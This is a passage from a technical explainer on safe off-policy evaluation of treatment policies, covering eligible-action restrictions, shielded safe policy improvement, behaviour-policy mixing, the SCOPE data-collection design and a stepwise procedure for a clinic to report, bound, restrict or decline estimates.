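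The formal guarantee for the restricted search is weak. If the rarest logged action has a probability of 0.01, it takes about 11.5 million logs to confirm with 95% confidence that one policy's divergence $D$ is below 0.1, with a margin of 0.04 on the mean weight. For a safety cost between 0 and 1, the cap $\kappa$ on $D$ should also depend on the cost limit, because a weighted estimate can miss up to $D$ of harm per decision. If the supported actions account for 0.03 falls per visit and the limit is 0.05, $\kappa$ can be at most 0.02.

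### Eligible actions

Keeping the mean weight near 1 does not rule out context avoidance, which inflates an estimate by removing the weight of patients with poor outcomes, because the mean is taken over all patients. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* gives an extreme example. In half of the cases, one action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. In the other half of the cases, half of the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5, so the best policy has a value of 0.

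Suppose the logs come from random actions and contain a single reward of 1, with every other reward zero or negative. A search that maximises the self-normalised estimate picks the logged action in that case and unlogged actions in all the others. The other rewards then get no weight, so the estimate is 1. If there are many actions and the search picks among the unlogged ones at random, the policy's true value is about −1.5. A separate validation set often fails to correct the estimate, because the policy avoids the same kinds of cases there.

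The proposed remedy allows an action for a patient only if a doctor took it for that patient or for someone in a similar state, then renormalises the policy's probabilities over these eligible actions. Requiring a minimum probability under the behaviour policy is less effective, because an action with a logged probability of 5% may still be missing from the records of every similar patient. If the policy changes only gradually between similar states, the restriction guarantees that some weight remains near every logged patient.

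In a simulator of brain-tumour treatment, policy values were scaled from 0 for random dosing to 100 for the best policy found by experiment. Self-normalised estimates were on average 16 points too high for policies restricted by behaviour probability and 1 point too low for policies restricted to eligible actions. The 16-point error has a standard error of 14 over five runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. On sepsis records from 2,995 test patients, the effective sample size was 298 with the behaviour-probability restriction and 437 with the eligible-action restriction.

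An action is eligible if the logs contain at least one similar patient who received it, so eligibility depends on a meaningful measure of similarity. A single recorded case can still leave a very large importance weight. Restricting the policy to eligible actions can also conflict with a safety rule. If doctors gave all similar patients the treatment that the rule forbids, no policy satisfies both restrictions, and the clinic needs a default action or new data.

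A policy can also stay close to the logs by deferring to doctors whenever the choice seems to matter little. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Wiens, 2025) used this approach for drugs that remove excess fluid, with records of 36,570 hospital stays and one decision a day for up to eight days. Of the 60 patient states, the policy left the decision to doctors in 36, recommended their usual choice in 22 and departed from it in two. Among patients who reached one of those two states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2% (95% interval for the reduction, 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points).

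When the policy defers to the doctors, the importance ratio for that decision is exactly 1. The 60 states were about equally common, so the policy made its own recommendation on roughly 40% of days. If doctors agreed with it 80% of the time on those days, the second moment of the importance weight over eight days would be about 2, compared with 6 if the policy never deferred. Doctors may still have had unrecorded reasons for their choices in the two states where the policy disagreed with them.

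### Shielded safe policy improvement

*Safe policy improvement* starts from a trusted baseline policy and changes it only where there are enough data. In one common version, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for every action with few records in a given state and moves the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. Those rarely recorded actions then have a ratio of 1 if the baseline is also the behaviour policy. However, any danger in the baseline remains where there are too few records to justify a change.

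Galesloot and colleagues combine this method with their data-based shield. They assume knowledge of which transitions are possible and calculate the shield as follows:

1. For each action in each state, estimate the probability of every possible next state, with a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ for an action recorded $N$ times.
2. Find the highest probability of harm that these margins allow, assuming the safest available actions from then on.
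3. Forbid the action if this probability reaches a threshold $\theta$.

To cover 100 possible transitions with an overall error probability of 10%, $\delta$ must be 0.001. An action with 100 records then has a margin of 19 percentage points. Even if the estimated risk of harm were zero, reducing the margin to five points would take about 1,520 records of the action in that state. A shield with a strict threshold will therefore forbid most actions unless it has a great deal of data.

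The shield also does not account for risk that the policy has already taken. Suppose an action has a 19% risk of harm and the threshold is 20%. The shield permits the action at each of five visits, because the calculation at each visit assumes that the doctor will be careful afterwards. A policy that takes the action every time harms 65% of patients, so the total harm over a trajectory still has to be tested separately.

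The shielded baseline also shares the forbidden actions' probability equally among the permitted ones, which can give rare actions large weights. Suppose the shield removes an action that doctors took 30% of the time and leaves two others with logged probabilities of 69% and 1%. Their new probabilities are 84% and 16%, so the rare action has a weight of 16, and the second moment of the weights for one decision is 3.6. Renormalising the logged probabilities of the permitted actions instead would give 1.4.

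In tests on four simulated problems, with 1,000 repetitions each, shielding generally improved the learned policies when data were scarce and made little difference when data were plentiful. On the largest problem, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst ten shielded runs averaged better results than all the unshielded runs together at every dataset size. On randomly generated problems, the shielded policies still had slightly negative average rewards with small datasets, which means some of them entered unsafe states.

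### Mixing in the behaviour policy

Nambiar and colleagues avoided the zero weights of deterministic policies by softening them. One way to *soften* a policy is to mix in the behaviour policy. If $a^*$ is the recommended action and $\varepsilon$ the amount of mixing, the softened policy is

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf 1\{a=a^*\}+\varepsilon\,\pi_b(a\mid s).$$

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use this formula with $\varepsilon=0.1$ to keep the effective sample size from becoming too small. The benefit is easy to calculate. If doctors choose the recommended action with probability $p$, its ratio is $(1-\varepsilon)/p+\varepsilon$ and every other action has a ratio of $\varepsilon$. The second moment for one decision is therefore

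$$1+(1-\varepsilon)^2\Big(\frac1p-1\Big).$$

The table applies this to a stay of 13 decisions, the average length in the 2018 sepsis audit, with $p=0.5$. The third column is the number of test patients in that audit, 3,855, divided by the second moment.

| Amount of mixing | Second moment over 13 decisions | Equivalent number of patients out of 3,855 | Stays that follow the recommendations throughout |
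|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,192 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10% | 2,240 | 1.7 | 51% |
| 25% | 331 | 12 | 18% |
| 50% | 18 | 212 | 2% |

Mixing in 10% removes the zero weights but leaves the estimate almost as unreliable as before. Mixing in 50% makes it usable, but only 2% of the softened policy's stays would follow the original recommendations from start to finish. The estimate describes the softened policy, so the clinic should deploy that version if it wants to rely on the estimate. With 10% mixing, the original and softened policies can diverge in 49% of stays, so for a safety cost between 0 and 1 per stay, their average costs could differ by as much as 0.49.

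With shorter steps, the same $\varepsilon$ also makes a softened policy more likely to depart from its recommendations at some point during a stay. Sun and Tang compare policies that act every one, two, four or eight hours over periods of up to 80 hours. If doctors agreed with the recommendations half the time at every step length, a softened eight-hour policy would follow its recommendations from start to finish in 60% of 80-hour stays, but an hourly policy would do so in fewer than 2%.

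Mixing the doctors' behaviour into the new policy can bring back actions that a safety rule forbids. If doctors take a forbidden action at 10% of visits, mixing in 10% of their behaviour brings it back at 1% of visits, and 12% of 13-visit trajectories will contain it at least once. With 50% mixing, that share rises to 49%. Mixing in only the permitted part of the doctors' behaviour, renormalised to sum to 1, keeps the rule intact. In this example, doing so raises the second moment with 50% mixing from 18 to 42, a modest increase in exchange for preserving the rule.

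### Collecting data with less variance and no more cost

If the clinic can run a new policy for a while, a separate data-collection policy $\mu$ can give a more precise estimate than the evaluation policy itself from the same amount of data, because a well-chosen $\mu$ can make the weighted rewards vary less than the rewards themselves. In *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024) present SCOPE, a method that looks for the data-collection policy with the lowest variance among those whose expected cost stays within a limit.

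Take a single decision where each action has a fixed reward. The weighted reward $\pi_e r/\mu$ has the same mean for every valid $\mu$, so its variance depends on $\mu$ only through its mean square. In each state, the problem is therefore

$$\min_\mu\ \sum_a\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)^2\,r(s,a)^2}{\mu(a\mid s)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,c(s,a)\le(1+\epsilon)\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\,c(s,a).$$

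Here $c$ is the cost and $\epsilon$ is the extra cost that the clinic will accept. With $\epsilon=0$, the data collection may cause no more expected harm than the evaluation policy would. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mu(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)\,|r(s,a)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\eta\,c(s,a)}},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\eta$ is zero unless the cost limit is binding. The best design takes an action more often if the evaluation policy does, or if its reward is large, and less often if it is harmful.

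Suppose a protocol keeps the dose for 40% of patients, raises it for 30% and switches the other 30% to another drug. The rewards are 0.4, 1 and 0.8 respectively. Only raising the dose can cause a fall, and it does so with a probability of 10%.

| Data-collection policy | Keep | Raise | Switch | Falls per visit | Variance of one weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol itself | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.030 | 0.066 |
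| Lowest variance, no cost limit | 23% | 43% | 34% | 0.043 | 0 |
| Lowest variance, SCOPE's limit | 28% | 30% | 42% | 0.030 | 0.039 |

The unlimited design has no variance because every weighted reward equals 0.7, the protocol's value, but it causes 43% more falls. SCOPE's design reduces the variance by 42% without causing more falls.

Designing $\mu$ requires the rewards, which the evaluation is supposed to measure. A rough estimate from old logs is enough, because the weights correct for whatever policy the clinic runs. A wrong estimate usually increases the variance without adding bias. The exception is when the design omits an action because its estimated reward is zero. SCOPE allows this because such an action adds nothing to the estimated reward, but the new logs will then contain no data on any harm it causes. If a treatment never helps and sometimes causes falls, data collected this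 way could make the protocol look safe.

### Extending the design to several decisions

With several decisions, the choice of $\mu$ at one visit affects the variance of everything that follows. SCOPE therefore works backwards from the last visit. It replaces the squared reward with $m_t(s,a)$, the mean square of the current reward plus the weighted later ones. At the last visit this is $r^2$. At earlier visits, expanding the square gives

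$$m_t(s,a)=2\,r(s,a)\,Q_t(s,a)-r(s,a)^2+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'}\frac{\pi_e(a'\mid s')^2}{\mu_{t+1}(a'\mid s')}\,m_{t+1}(s',a')\Big],$$

where $Q_t$ is the evaluation policy's expected future reward and the average is over the next state $s'$. At each visit, the method solves the one-step problem with $m_t$ in place of $r^2$. It also replaces the immediate costs with expected future costs, assuming that later visits follow the part of $\mu$ it has already designed. It can estimate all these quantities from single logged transitions, for example with fitted Q-evaluation.

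Chen and colleagues prove that, if these quantities are exact, the estimate is unbiased and has no more variance than one obtained by running the evaluation policy. The expected total cost is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the evaluation policy's. Their limit applies from every state at every step, so it is stricter than a limit on the total cost.

They tested the method with $\epsilon=0$ on grid worlds and on five robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In a grid world with 1,000 states, a SCOPE trajectory had 0.86 times the cost of one from the evaluation policy, while a trajectory from an earlier design that minimised variance without a limit had 1.60 times the cost. The earlier design was slightly more accurate for the same number of trajectories, but SCOPE was more accurate for the same total cost. For the robot tasks, the table shows the cost needed to match the accuracy that the evaluation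 policy reaches at a cost of 1,000.

| Task | Design without a cost limit | SCOPE | Saved by SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,136 | 746 | 25% |
| Hopper | 824 | 552 | 45% |
| Double pendulum | 1,014 | 681 | 32% |
| Pendulum | 615 | 425 | 58% |
| Walker | 1,031 | 694 | 31% |

On three of the five tasks, ignoring cost made the evaluation more expensive than simply running the policy.

SCOPE's guarantee is relative to the protocol being evaluated. If that protocol would cause 0.30 falls per patient, a SCOPE design may also cause 0.30, even if the clinic's limit is 0.05. Meeting the constraint therefore does not show that the protocol is safe. A fixed limit could replace the relative one, but sometimes no policy can meet it, such as when the limit is 5% and a patient has a 6% risk of falling whatever the doctor does.

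The method also needs old logs good enough to estimate the costs of the evaluation policy's actions. In the grid-world tests, these logs came from many different policies, which gave much better coverage than a clinic with one established practice would have. If there are too few logs, Chen and colleagues recommend running the evaluation policy directly, but a clinic cannot safely do that before it knows the policy's cost.

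Errors in a simulator can also lead to a poor choice of data-collection policy. In *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) choose the policy that gives the lowest-variance estimate under the worst plausible errors in the simulated transitions. In their experiments, policies chosen this way were less sensitive to such errors than those from earlier methods. The method has no cost constraint, so it does not make data collection safer.

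### Designs that protect current performance

Companies often explore by following their current policy most of the time and choosing actions at random otherwise. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) show that this can waste much of the permitted exploration. They require the new policy to earn at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the current policy's reward, whatever the rewards are. If rewards can be anything from 0 to 1, the new policy meets this requirement only if every action keeps at least $\alpha$ times its current probability.

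In the paper's example, the current policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. Mixing in as much uniform exploration as the limit allows gives 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48. The better design first assigns the required minimums of 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, then adds the remaining 0.20 to the rarest actions until their probabilities are equal, giving 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. For a policy that always takes the rarest action, the better design lowers the largest weight from 4.9 to 3.8.

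Their design aims to cover every action equally well. For comparing one new policy with current practice, Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, minimise

$$\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi_e(a)-\pi_b(a)\big)^2}{\mu(a)}$$

with the same kind of minimum probabilities. Actions that both policies take equally often need no extra data. Suppose current practice has probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 and the new policy 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If every action must keep 80% of its current probability, the best design is 0.32, 0.28 and 0.40. A mixture of 80% current practice and 20% new policy satisfies the same limit but needs about 37% more data, judging by this formula. The design is for estimating a difference in reward, so it may be inefficient for checking one policy's cost against a fixed limit.

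A guarantee on reward also does not limit harm. Zhu and Kveton's design takes the rarest actions more often, and doctors may avoid those actions because they are dangerous. The rule can be adapted to limit harm by defining the reward as the absence of harm. In the clinic where doctors never refer patients, 2% of patients fall and the limit is 0.05 falls per visit. Safety then requires $\alpha=0.95/0.98=0.969$, so the clinic can refer about 3.1% of patients at random and stay within the limit in expectation even if every referred patient falls.

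A pilot of this kind can supply the missing evidence. The full protocol refers 30% of patients, and the earlier calculation showed that it meets the limit if the risk of a fall after a referral is at most 12%. To show this with 95% confidence, the clinic needs 24 referrals without a fall, which takes about 780 patients in the pilot. The full protocol would need only 80 patients, but it would not guarantee a limit on harm during the test. If the true risk is 2%, the chance of seeing no falls in 24 referrals is 62%. The clinic could instead plan for 38 referrals and allow at most one fall, which gives the same confidence and raises the chance of passing to 82%. Because the clinic chooses the patients at random, unrecorded reasons for a referral cannot distort the comparison.

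### Measuring reward and measuring harm

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* derives the logging policy that gives the most precise estimate for single decisions with yes-or-no outcomes. This policy takes each action with probability proportional to $\pi_e(a\mid s)\sqrt{r(s,a)}$, where $r(s,a)$ is the probability of success. The square root replaces SCOPE's plain reward because each action's outcome is now random. For example, if two actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time and the new policy takes the first with probability 10%, the best logging policy takes it with probability 25%. If nothing is known about the rewards, or if the new policy is deterministic, the best choice is to run the new policy itself.

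This design never earns less reward than the evaluation policy, so it improves precision without sacrificing performance. When the outcome is a harm, however, the added precision comes with more harm. Suppose a protocol divides patients equally between a treatment with a 10% risk of a fall and one with a 1% risk. The formula assigns 76% of patients to the riskier treatment. Compared with following the protocol, this design needs 22% fewer patients for the same precision but causes about 10% more falls in total. A clinic that wants to minimise harm during the evaluation should therefore not use the design that measures harm most precisely.

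A company that expects to evaluate several policies can use one design for all of them by replacing $\pi_e$ with the square root of each action's average squared probability across the policies. If its reward estimates are noisy, it should move them towards their average across actions before calculating the design's probabilities. An efficient design can require far fewer records when there are many actions. In one simulation with 10,000 actions, 1,000 records from a policy that chose among the ten most promising actions gave the same accuracy as 100,000 records from random choices. However, the evaluation policy chose among the ten best actions, so the efficient design already resembled it closely.

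### Report, bound, restrict, collect or decline

The clinic should set its safety limit, the precision it needs and its test before looking at the outcomes. It can then work through the options in order of how much they change:

1. Report the estimate if doctors took all the necessary actions in comparable states, the weights give enough precision, and the upper bound on cost is within the limit. The records must also contain the doctors' main reasons for their choices.
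2. If some actions have no records, report the range of values that the data allow. The protocol is acceptable if the whole range is within the limit and unacceptable if the whole range is above it.
3. If the range crosses the limit, restrict or soften the policy and recalculate the weights. Records that influenced the change should not serve as the final test.
4. If the restricted policy gives up too much benefit, collect new data under a limit that holds even if the untested action is as harmful as it could plausibly be. The new records can then narrow the range.
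5. Decline to give an estimate if no such pilot is possible. The clinic keeps its current practice, and the analyst reports what share of the protocol's decisions has no usable records and what data would fill the gap.

The clinic without any logged referrals would stop at the second step when evaluating the protocol that refers 30% of patients, because the range of 0.014 to 0.314 falls per visit includes the limit of 0.05. Cutting referrals to 3% narrows the range to between 0.019 and 0.049, which is below the limit. If the estimated 2% risk for other patients is accurate, the clinic could therefore adopt the restricted protocol at once and use the referrals it generates to decide whether to refer more.
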